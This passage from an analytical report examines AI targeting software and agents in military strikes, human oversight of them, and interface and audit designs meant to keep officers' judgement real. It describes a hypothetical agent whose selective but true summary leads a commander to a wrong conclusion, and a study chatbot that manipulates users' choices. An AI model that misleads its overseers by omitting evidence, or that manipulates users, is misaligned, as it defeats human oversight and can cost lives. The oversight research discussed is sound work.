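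These claims can be reconciled. People could have entered the site in a database years ago and failed to update the entry, and Maven could have recommended the site in February because the entry was still there. Relying too much on AI is also a human error. GZERO Media reasonably complains that critics blamed AI for the strike before there was evidence that anyone had used it, but it would be just as premature to clear the software while the findings are secret.

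People who might be expected to know have said little more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has had a contract dispute with the Pentagon, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. Both may well be right, but a person also made the final decision to shoot down Iran Air 655, so an inquiry has to do more than establish that a human decided.

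The Pentagon has been slow to release its findings on the strike that hit a school in Iran. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the war. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them.

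### How one stale record passes every check

Targeting staffs check a strike several times before it happens, but most of these checks start from the same record, so even an obvious mistake in it can survive several of them. The table traces an invented case in which a database entry correctly described a building as part of a naval base ten years ago, but the building has since become a school.

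| Step | What the staff ask | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Does the database list this as a military site? | Yes |
| Legal review | May we attack a naval base? | Yes |
| Choice of weapon | What would destroy a building of this size? | A cruise missile |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Which civilians are near the base? | The neighbours, but not the pupils |
| Approval | Did the staff complete the earlier steps? | Yes |
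| Assessment | Did the missile hit the chosen coordinates? | Yes |

Nobody in this process was careless in their own step. The lawyer is right that a naval base is a lawful target, and the missile hits the point the planners chose. Greater precision makes the outcome worse, because a less accurate missile might have landed in the playing field. The estimate of civilian harm is the most misleading step, because it looks like a separate safeguard but relies on the same entry for the building's purpose as the other steps.

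Suppose four reviewers would each miss an error one time in ten. If they work from separate evidence, all four will miss the same error only once in 10,000 times. If they all read only the same entry, the fourth is no more likely to notice the school than the first. A file with four signatures therefore looks much safer than a file with one, but it may not be. Fused scores become overconfident in the same way when they count the same evidence twice.

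Software can spread a stale entry further by copying it into a ranked list, a map and a summary. An officer who sees the same label in all three may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Faster work also removes the idle moments in which somebody might have looked at a newer photograph out of curiosity. The underlying problem is older than these systems. In 1999, American forces relying on flawed intelligence bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work but had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

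Someone has to check the target by looking at the place itself. In the invented case, a recent image showing a playground would be enough. A reviewer could easily examine one in 20 minutes, but in 20 seconds could do little more than confirm that the entry exists. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the US military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions in Minab. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points to an apparent failure to verify the target, but warns that proving a war crime is notoriously difficult. A UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

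### The military case for these systems

Supporters of targeting software can also cite the Minab case in its favour. An analyst had noticed the change, but the information was lost between systems that people had failed to connect. Software that combined every note, photograph and database entry about a site might have shown the analyst's remark to the officer who approved the strike. Maven is meant to combine sources in this way, and the IDF similarly says that its own database is meant to produce up-to-date layers of information about militants.

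Software could also do the maintenance that Tenet's staff had no time for. Suppose a military has 1,000 targets on file, 20 of them outdated. A program compares each entry with new satellite images and flags 80% of the outdated entries and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 114 entries, including 16 of the 20 outdated ones. Reviewing those 114 for 20 minutes each would take 38 person-hours, compared with 333 for the whole list. Such a program can be fairly inaccurate and still save lives, because a false alarm takes only 20 minutes of a reviewer's time. Reviewers would still have to remember that four outdated entries remained unflagged.

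The same level of accuracy is much more dangerous in a program that proposes targets. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and image recognition has improved since, so they are a poor guide to what Maven can do now. But they show that the US military was willing to deploy the software when its analysts were better at this task.

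The argument about staff is the hardest to assess. If software frees 1,980 people from routine work, a commander could make strikes better informed by asking some of them to check old records, phone people who know the area, or watch a site for another day. But a government can also respond by cutting staff or adding targets. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, before the war on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Warnings from the software also help only if somebody has the job of answering them before a strike can go ahead. If CNN's sources are right, the software did warn that the intelligence was old, and people ignored it.

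Better-informed strikes can also kill more people in total. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes and 4% of them hit the wrong place. New software halves the error rate to 2% but allows 500 strikes in the same period, so the number that hit the wrong place rises from 4 to 10. Ben Daniel argues that something like this happened in Gaza, where greater precision became a reason to use more force. The other 490 strikes might shorten the war and save lives elsewhere, but that claim requires separate evidence. Feldstein thinks that leaders in the war on Iran confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

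Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing routines, he argues, will repeat such errors faster. He is less interested in whether a person or a machine makes the decision than in whether anyone checks the results. He told O'Connor that the lack of such checks is the biggest risk, because without them a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

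## Can a person still judge when AI agents gather and interpret the evidence?

A reviewer who suspects that a database entry is out of date can ask for a newer photograph. This safeguard depends on a person deciding what to look at, and the US military now plans to give part of that decision to AI agents, which use a language model to plan their own steps towards a goal and carry them out. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that when such agents combine and interpret intelligence for lethal operations, human judgement no longer has any real effect in that part of the process. She also applies this claim to agents that help to manage a battle, but accepts that people can usefully control some other military AI.

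### What a language model adds

Davidovic starts with Lattice, command software from the company Anduril. It merges data from drones, cameras, radars and surveillance towers into one picture, recommends actions such as sending a drone for a closer look, and can pass orders to the vehicles and weapons connected to it. There is no public evidence that Lattice has a language model at its core, but Davidovic uses it to show what one would change.

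With older fusion software, engineers have to decide beforehand what matters. They can program an alert for anything that crosses a perimeter, but a commander can't tell the software halfway through an operation that there may be a hostage. The sensors also have to share a coordinate system and label objects consistently. Davidovic thinks that when the sensors disagree, such software probably just displays the reading with the highest confidence.

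In her main example, a commander tells an agent in ordinary language that one of several trucks probably has a hostage in it, and asks which one. The agent divides the request into steps, searches the available data, assesses what it finds, and repeats this until it has an answer. It might find that three cameras picked up a little blue at one truck that matches the hostage's clothing, and report the probability that the hostage is in that truck, with its reasons. It could also recognise that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera estimate of 38 mph probably belong to the same truck, even if no engineer had written a rule for that pair of sensors.

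This would be a real improvement. Nobody has time to write new software during a hostage rescue, and a person watching hundreds of video feeds could easily miss a patch of blue.

### Which decisions move to the machine

Davidovic traces these benefits to four features, and argues that each moves a decision from a person to the agent.

The first is initiative, which lets the agent decide what evidence to collect and when it has enough. If shade from trees changed a vehicle's apparent colour on an earlier mission, the agent might accept lower confidence this time, or send another sensor, without consulting anyone. The agent also decides when to ask a human. Older software stops for human input at points its designers fixed. Designers can give an agent a similar rule, such as "ask an officer if the identification is doubtful", but a language model then has to interpret "doubtful". If the agent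 never asks, the officer may not know there was any doubt.

Interpretation means deciding what the evidence shows. A drone's video might show four vehicles, while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. An AI agent could treat the mismatch as a clue instead of averaging the numbers. Davidovic warns that language models make such conclusions harder to explain, partly because their output varies by chance, and that this makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

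An agent that pursues sub-goals decides what an order requires. If it is told to maintain air superiority over a sector, it might divide the task into surveillance, identifying threats and planning interceptions, then change the priorities when a new aircraft appears on radar. In the hostage case, it might rank a second view of the trucks as more urgent and move a drone that was watching a nearby road for civilians, although the commander never chose between those two uses. Researchers working on COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, regard communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

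Finally, the agent's memory changes over time, which can affect all these choices. The agent may raise the threat rating of an area it rated low six hours ago because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush in an earlier battle. That could be a good inference. But the agent may also treat two situations differently when they look identical to an officer, and the officer can't easily tell whether it has used relevant experience or made a mistake.

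### A minimum for human judgement

Davidovic notes that people want human judgement for different purposes, including safety, responsibility and dignity. She proposes a minimum requirement for all of them, which is that human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of the outcome. She uses "explanation" in the ordinary sense, to mean the factors we would mention first if asked why the outcome occurred.

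A person can help cause a strike without exercising enough judgement over it. Someone who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on helps cause each strike, but their judgement doesn't explain the choice of target. Davidovic argues that combining and analysing intelligence often determines why an army hits one target and not another. If an AI agent does that work, its actions are the main explanation for the choice, and human judgement falls below the minimum.

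This test identifies a problem that the idea of a pivotal input misses. An officer with a veto is pivotal whenever the software proposes a strike, but may approve every proposal because the agent's summary always looks convincing, in which case the officer's judgement explains very little of the outcome.

However, the agent's analysis may explain why the army attacked this building instead of the one next door without explaining why it used a small bomb and waited until evening. An officer may have made those choices to spare the neighbours. Davidovic's argument works best for identifying targets. It extends to proportionality only when the officer also depends on the agent to find out who the neighbours are and when they go out.

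### Testing, supervision and the final decision

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they develop and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that a person need not make every decision in the targeting process. But she thinks human judgement can be too remote from an outcome to explain it, and that this happens when an agent sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans. This is convincing for an agent with a broad task and a long memory. It is less convincing for an agent that may only search five named trucks for a blue jacket and keeps nothing from earlier missions, because the judgement of the people who set those limits would explain much of what it did.

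Another objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, but doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time. Another AI system would have to check the agent's work and interpret what it saw. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether there is a hostage in the truck. She leaves open whether such supervision could be enough.

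Her reply concentrates on checking the agent's process, but checking the result is often easier. A scout who can see the hostage's face through binoculars doesn't need to know how the agent searched the video. Checking the result fails only if the agent selected every view of the truck that anyone has.

That problem also affects the third objection, that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's decision to file charges.

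A calculation shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose the hostage is equally likely to be in any of five trucks, and the commander intends to attack the other four. A camera has a 60% chance of picking up blue on the hostage's truck and a 20% chance on any other, and the cameras' errors are independent. Of the twelve cameras that have viewed the third truck, three picked up blue and nine did not, but the agent mentions only the three in its summary.

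| Evidence about the third truck | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the hostage is there |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| The three cameras that picked up blue | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 87% |
| All twelve cameras | 27 ÷ 512, or about 0.05 | About 1% |

Each camera that recorded no blue halves the odds that the hostage is in the third truck, so nine such cameras divide them by 512. A commander who reads the summary will spare the third truck and attack the others, one of which almost certainly holds the hostage. Everything in the summary is true, and studying it for longer wouldn't reveal the mistake.

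Wood and colleagues think that software which only processes intelligence need not displace human judgement about strikes. They worry more about software that nominates targets, but acknowledge that both kinds can make the same mistakes. The agent in this example answered a question about a hostage without nominating any targets, yet its answer determined which trucks the commander would attack.

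Still, the prosecutor was helpless only because the alibi was hidden. If the prosecutor could search the police files, or the commander could ask how many cameras had viewed the truck and check the answer, their judgement could again affect the outcome. Davidovic shows that making the final decision is not enough on its own, but she doesn't rule out that the ability to check the evidence could make it enough.

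### How an agent differs from a human staff

Commanders have always relied on other people to filter and interpret evidence. A general can exercise judgement without listening to every intercepted call. Human staff also make serious mistakes. On the USS Vincennes, a petty officer reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

*AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests that AI agents could reduce groupthink, bias and the tendency to seek a superior's favour. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen reports that smaller staffs produce better options more quickly than large traditional ones. Jensen also wants human experts to verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. The Pentagon office responsible for adopting AI paid for the work, which is a reason to treat its optimism with some caution.

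Davidovic's minimum gives one difference between human analysts and AI agents. If an analyst misreads a photograph, a human judgement still explains the strike, even if the commander knew nothing about it. That is true, but it does little for the people in the building, and other differences matter more in practice.

A commander can ask an analyst what the report left out, and the analyst can refuse to support a strike or stand trial for concealing evidence. An agent can also answer questions, but the reasons it gives may not match the process that produced its conclusion, and nobody can put it on trial. Analysts tend to make different mistakes, whereas agents that run on the same model may all misread the same kind of vehicle. If ten headquarters use that model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate staffs.

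Familiarity with an analyst or a system also helps a commander judge its reports. Over several months, a commander may learn that one analyst exaggerates threats and another is careful about civilians. The US Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, wants suppliers' newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Newer models may well be more accurate, but a commander could lose a system just after learning where it goes wrong.

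An agent could be easier to hold to account than a human staff in one respect, because engineers can record every search it makes and every source it opens. Investigators of the Vincennes had to work out what sailors had said from conflicting memories. A record of the agent's searches would have exposed the nine missing cameras, but it would help the hostage only if somebody read it before the attack.

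### What the US military has announced

The 30-day target comes from an AI strategy that the Secretary of War issued on 9 January 2026. One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend. The department is therefore knowingly accepting some of the risk that Davidovic sees when agents set their own sub-goals.

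The Department of War launched Agent Network in June with Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That assurance doesn't answer Davidovic, because an agent that assembles the options can largely determine which target a person selects. The department also promised rigorous testing during development and fielding.

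Supervising the agents may be difficult. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

In a separate project, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a fleet of drones and other unmanned vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) explains that one service member without special training could, in theory, direct a group of vehicles by speech or text. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped launch the contest, said that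 the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. This is an aim for the competitors, and the announcement offers no evidence that any of them can meet it.

Several participants tried to limit what the language model would do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no role in targeting authority or weapons integration. Defence officials also wanted generative AI limited to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review.

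Translation is a sensible limit but can still involve judgement, since "Keep those trucks away from the bridge" might mean blocking the road or destroying the trucks. Later stages of the contest go beyond translation to "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually whole missions from "launch to termination", according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Daily Tribune (2026). On 19 November the department said the programme had advanced and that the department would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

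Agents that gather and interpret evidence for targeting are mostly plans and prototypes. Maven included a language model during the war on Iran, but accounts of what it did conflict, and they don't establish that it chose which evidence to gather. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes an Army task force that has "mapped out" an entire team of agents, but their job is to protect computer networks. The public record shows that the United States is developing agents for targeting, but not that one assembled the evidence behind a particular strike. Militaries keep such details secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

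### Davidovic's alternative to a ban

If these agents can't meet the minimum, the obvious response is to ban them from this work, but Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic because industry already uses such agents widely and militaries have begun to use them in some forms. Widespread use doesn't by itself make a ban unrealistic, since states have banned chlorine as a weapon even though industry uses it widely. Verification is a bigger obstacle, because an inspector would struggle to tell whether a fusion program contained a language model, and an update could add one overnight.

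Davidovic proposes instead that governments stop relying on human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't be effective. She calls a final signature in such cases "window dressing" that distracts from measures that might work. She wants new ways to test agents, including deliberate attempts to make them fail and trials of people and agents working together. She also wants safeguards that no language model interprets. For example, ordinary code could withhold an agent's answer about the truck until the commander had seen the results from all twelve cameras.

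Davidovic would limit how far any remaining human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on why people want that judgement. This is sensible, but a military in a hurry might abolish the signature as she advises without building anything to replace it. Better testing also can't replace human judgement for every purpose. It could make mistaken strikes rarer, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person must consider each death.

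## Which designs give the person real control?

If a military keeps requiring an officer's approval, it has to change the conditions under which the officer gives it. Automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so designers may be able to reduce it. But most tests of remedies have used civilian tasks, and some plausible remedies have failed or made wrong advice more persuasive.

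### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer who first sees the software's label, "command post", may only check whether the photographs fit it. One remedy is to hide the label until the officer has examined the photographs, the phone data and the database entry, and has recorded a judgement and how sure they are of it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two related ones with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table covers only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

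| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Made to think first | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think first more than tripled their correct answers, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three methods of making them think first didn't differ significantly, so answering before seeing the advice may be no better than waiting half a minute for it. Over all questions, people made to think first scored 57% and those who saw the advice at once scored 56%. They seem to have rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target.

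Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A researcher suggests in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that professionals in high-stakes work may better tolerate the friction of these designs.

Recording a judgement doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimate first and still moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if the AI is as good as the expert. But only the first answer is independent evidence, so the system should keep both and ask the officer what changed their mind. An officer whose first impression is wrong may also become surer of it when the software makes the same mistake. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*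 that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement.

Demanding more effort from people doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices while they planned a trip and a presentation. They followed its steering 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% with a short warning at the right moment. Also requiring them to write a reply had no detectable further benefit, although the groups of 30 were too small to reveal a modest one.

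Experienced officers may need these remedies less than online volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified seven studies in which specialists did a task from their own work. Those studies found much weaker automation bias or none.

### Sources, dates and shared origins

When software has copied one outdated database entry into a map, a ranked list and a summary, the officer needs to see that all three come from the same entry. Each item on the screen should therefore show its original source and the date a person last checked it, which may be years before the software last copied it. If two classifiers relied on that entry, the screen should group their results with it.

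Showing people what each source concluded can make them less likely to correct an AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and on the technical details. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but reduced the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the separate verdicts disagreed, people corrected about 46% of the mistakes whether or not they could see the disagreement.

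The agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the same model had produced both verdicts, and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. A row of ticks beside "image", "phones" and "database" could similarly make the officer less likely to notice a mistake. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability, but they have not yet tested either idea. They also cite earlier work in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as confirmation even after hearing that only independent support should count. Merging dependent items is therefore safer than adding a warning beside them.

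This requires someone to record where every item came from, which is expensive and sometimes impossible, for example when an ally won't name a source. The screen can then show "origin unknown", and the software can treat the item as a possible copy of the others.

### Contrary evidence and uncertainty

The commander looking for a hostage read about the three cameras that had detected blue but not about the nine that hadn't. A better display would give both numbers, show the best evidence for and against the label side by side, and list what nobody has checked, such as whether the neighbours are at home.

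An explanation of the machine's reasoning is a poor substitute for this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Explanations brought no significant further improvement, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

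Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second-best answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Similarly, an officer shown contrary evidence can come to doubt the AI's label for a building and still not know what the building is.

The wording of the machine's output may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often when the case involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the biased AI flagged a risk of violence without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased. By analogy, the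 officer's screen could say "possible command post" instead of "strike recommended". That leaves the choice of action to the officer, but the flag can still be wrong about the building.

Leaving some of the reasoning to the person can also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions for shortest routes and text corrections. In targeting, designers could leave out part of the machine's argument, but they should always show all the evidence.

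### A separate way to check

An officer's doubt is most useful when they can act on it, for example by sending a drone for a new look, telephoning someone who knows the street, or consulting an analyst who hasn't seen the machine's label. The check must not rely on the database or model that produced the label, and its result has to reach the person deciding. The crew of the USS Sides judged Iran Air 655 correctly, but the captain of the Vincennes still shot it down.

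*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists second opinions among the remedies that have a positive influence. But the evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not the AI was right. A fresh photograph of the building has an advantage over another opinion because it adds a fact. It also takes a drone and perhaps ten minutes, so a military that offers this check has to set aside aircraft and staff for it.

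### No strike when time runs out

If an officer is still unsure when time runs out, their silence should not count as approval. Under a "no strike" default, a strike needs active approval, and an unanswered target nomination goes back into the queue with the officer's notes attached.

The argument for letting a target nomination expire unless an officer approves it is that a building wrongly spared can be targeted again later, while killing people by mistake can't be undone. But if the building really is a command post, it may harm people in the meantime. The default also does little if commanders treat every expired nomination as a failure, because officers will learn to press "approve" in the last second.

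### As many nominations as people can review

Reviewers' time limits how many nominations they can review properly. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, three reviewers who each work six hours in a shift can handle 54 nominations, or 27 if each needs a second independent review. If the software produces 200, the rest should wait or the military should find more reviewers.

Raising the score a building needs before the software nominates it would also shorten the queue, but it would change which mistakes remain. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial software had wrongly matched. Reviewers missed 8.5% of the software's errors at the loosest setting studied and 21% at the strictest, because the wrong matches that remained looked more alike.

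A stricter setting can still be worthwhile. If it reduced the wrong nominations from 100 to 10, reviewers with those miss rates would let about two through instead of about nine. But the military could no longer assume that reviewers would catch nine errors in ten. At the strictest setting, the share of errors that reviewers missed varied nearly twofold among four programs of similar accuracy. A buyer choosing between two equally accurate targeting programs should therefore test which one's mistakes reviewers catch more often.

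A shorter queue doesn't keep people alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-ray images find a smaller share of the targets, and look at fewer objects in each image, when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do.

### Protection for people who refuse

An officer who has time and good evidence may still approve a bad strike if refusing would harm their career. Crick notes that an override gives little assurance if the organisation discourages its use in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and lists organisational protection among the things a reviewer needs.

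If refusing a strike requires a page of reasons and approving it requires one click, a tired officer will tend to approve. One remedy listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is to require a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. A military could also keep refusal counts out of promotion files and require any superior who overrules a refusal to sign for the strike personally.

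These rules could protect an officer who refuses everything to avoid blame. Reviewers outside the officer's chain of command should examine the quality of refusals, but nobody should set a target for the number of refusals.

### How to audit control

Commanders can't use the refusal rate to show that review works. The invented figures below, in which each unit reviews 1,000 nominations, illustrate why.

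| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong nominations refused | 9 | 10 |
| Sound nominations refused | 11 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 1 | 190 |

A unit with good software and alert officers could have the same low refusal rate as one with poor software and passive officers, so a low rate is little proof of real control. Nor is a high rate, since an officer could refuse about 50% of the software's recommendations by tossing a coin.

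Planting false nominations would reveal the difference between the two units. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that airports already use to project pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners see threats more often, receive frequent feedback and leave a record of how many they find. A targeting staff could likewise insert a file in which the database lists the site as a barracks but last week's photograph shows a playground. Separate code would have to block every planted file from reaching a weapon, whatever the officer answered.

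By planting 100 files that contain errors, a military could estimate an officer's catch rate without waiting for thousands of real nominations to produce as many errors. However, officers may start to approve doubtful files because they assume the files are only tests, so the rules should treat approving a planted file as seriously as a near miss. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because catching an obvious playground is little evidence that an officer would catch a taxi firm with aerials on its roof.

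Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure for AI systems that write and test software, and it would expose this problem in targeting too:

coincident-failure ratio = share missed of the machine's own errors ÷ share missed of errors planted independently

The ratio compares the share of the software's own errors that officers miss with the share of planted errors they miss. A ratio of 1 means that the officers' failures are independent of the software's. If officers miss 30% of the software's own errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and they tend to go wrong where the software does. To measure how many of the software's own errors officers miss, investigators have to re-examine a random sample of approved nominations using fresh evidence, because auditing only refusals would never reveal a mistake that everyone accepted.

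Review times can show that a review was only a formality, but they can't prove that the officer thought about the decision. An auditor should look at the whole range of times, because an average of ten minutes could mean that half the reviews took 20 seconds and the other half almost 20 minutes. A log of which photographs the officer opened before approving is more informative.

An audit must also check whether refusals changed the outcome. Suppose an officer refused 20 strikes, but the military hit 14 of those buildings within a week because a colleague who never saw the refusals approved them. At most six refusals had a lasting effect. If new evidence had answered the officer's objection in some of the 14 cases, those refusals would also have worked, because they led someone to check. Where a system combines a person's answer with other inputs into one score, engineers can rerun past cases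 with the answer reversed and count how often the outcome changes.

### The officer's decision, redesigned

Software flags a building as a command post. The nomination waits until an officer is free, and that officer has 20 minutes to review it. The screen shows the roof, the phone records and a database entry that nobody has checked for six years, but not the software's "command post" label. The officer writes "unclear, could be a business".

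The software then gives its answer. Two classifiers support it, but the screen groups them together because both used the old entry. Beside them, the screen shows the evidence against the label, that none of the last eleven photographs shows a military vehicle. The officer asks for a drone, which finds a row of taxis in the yard. The officer refuses the strike, which cancels it and sends the database entry for correction, so the building doesn't return to the queue the next morning.

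If the drone had found staff cars and soldiers, the officer would still have had to consider the family next door. The screen offers a smaller bomb and a delay as well as "approve" and "refuse". Suppose the officer delays the strike until evening and requires another look before launch. The system records this as a judgement about civilian harm, without changing the probability that the building is a command post. If the family is at home that evening, the strike needs a new decision.

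The officer could still misread the drone's pictures, and a real command post could direct artillery fire during those 20 minutes. In such an emergency, a commander could shorten the review but would have to record the reason and accept responsibility for doing so.

### When there are only seconds

These designs don't help a ship's crew with 20 seconds before a missile hits. If they must record a first impression, request a photograph and compare weapons, they will die. A "no strike" default would also kill them whenever someone hesitated.

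The best reply is that people must exercise their judgement earlier, by limiting where the missile defence system may fire, for how long and at what. This is close to what Hepworth and colleagues mean by command. For these limits to reflect real judgement, the commander needs to know what else could enter the area and how often the system mistakes it for a missile.

Suppose six airliners an hour cross the defended area, and the system mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. Switching it on for the four hours in which an attack is likely exposes 24 airliners, with about a 0.24% chance of shooting one down. Leaving it on for 30 days exposes 4,320, and the chance rises to about 35%. Moving the defended area away from the air route would also reduce the risk. A commander can consider these figures calmly the day before. Permission to run the system should expire unless someone renews it.

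Limits on target type are harder to set. A rule that the system may fire only at objects flying much faster than an airliner would have protected Iran Air 655, but some anti-ship missiles fly at about an airliner's speed. To defend against those missiles, a commander has to accept more risk to aircraft or rely on other signs, such as height and direction. Narrower criteria based on the threat in Iraq might have spared the Tornado in 2003.

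Even with good limits on where and when the system may fire, nobody decides whether to fire at the particular object on the radar, and a doubt that arises in the last ten seconds may come too late. If the object is an airliner, nobody has considered the people aboard, except as part of a risk that someone accepted the day before. The commander can answer for choosing the area and the hours, but that will not satisfy those who want a person to deliberate about each death. A crew member should still be able to stop the system, but no plan should depend on their reacting in time.

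These losses are easier to accept when the target is usually an unmanned missile and waiting would kill the crew, but much harder to justify when the targets are buildings and people on the ground, where a commander who has allowed only seconds for a decision can usually allow more time.

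## What do laws and official policies now require?

No treaty specifies how much time or what evidence an officer must be given before approving a strike. Governments came closest to agreeing on the human role on 4 September 2026, when a group of their experts meeting in Geneva adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons. The report isn't binding, and it doesn't cover most software that only nominates targets.

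### From the December draft to the September report

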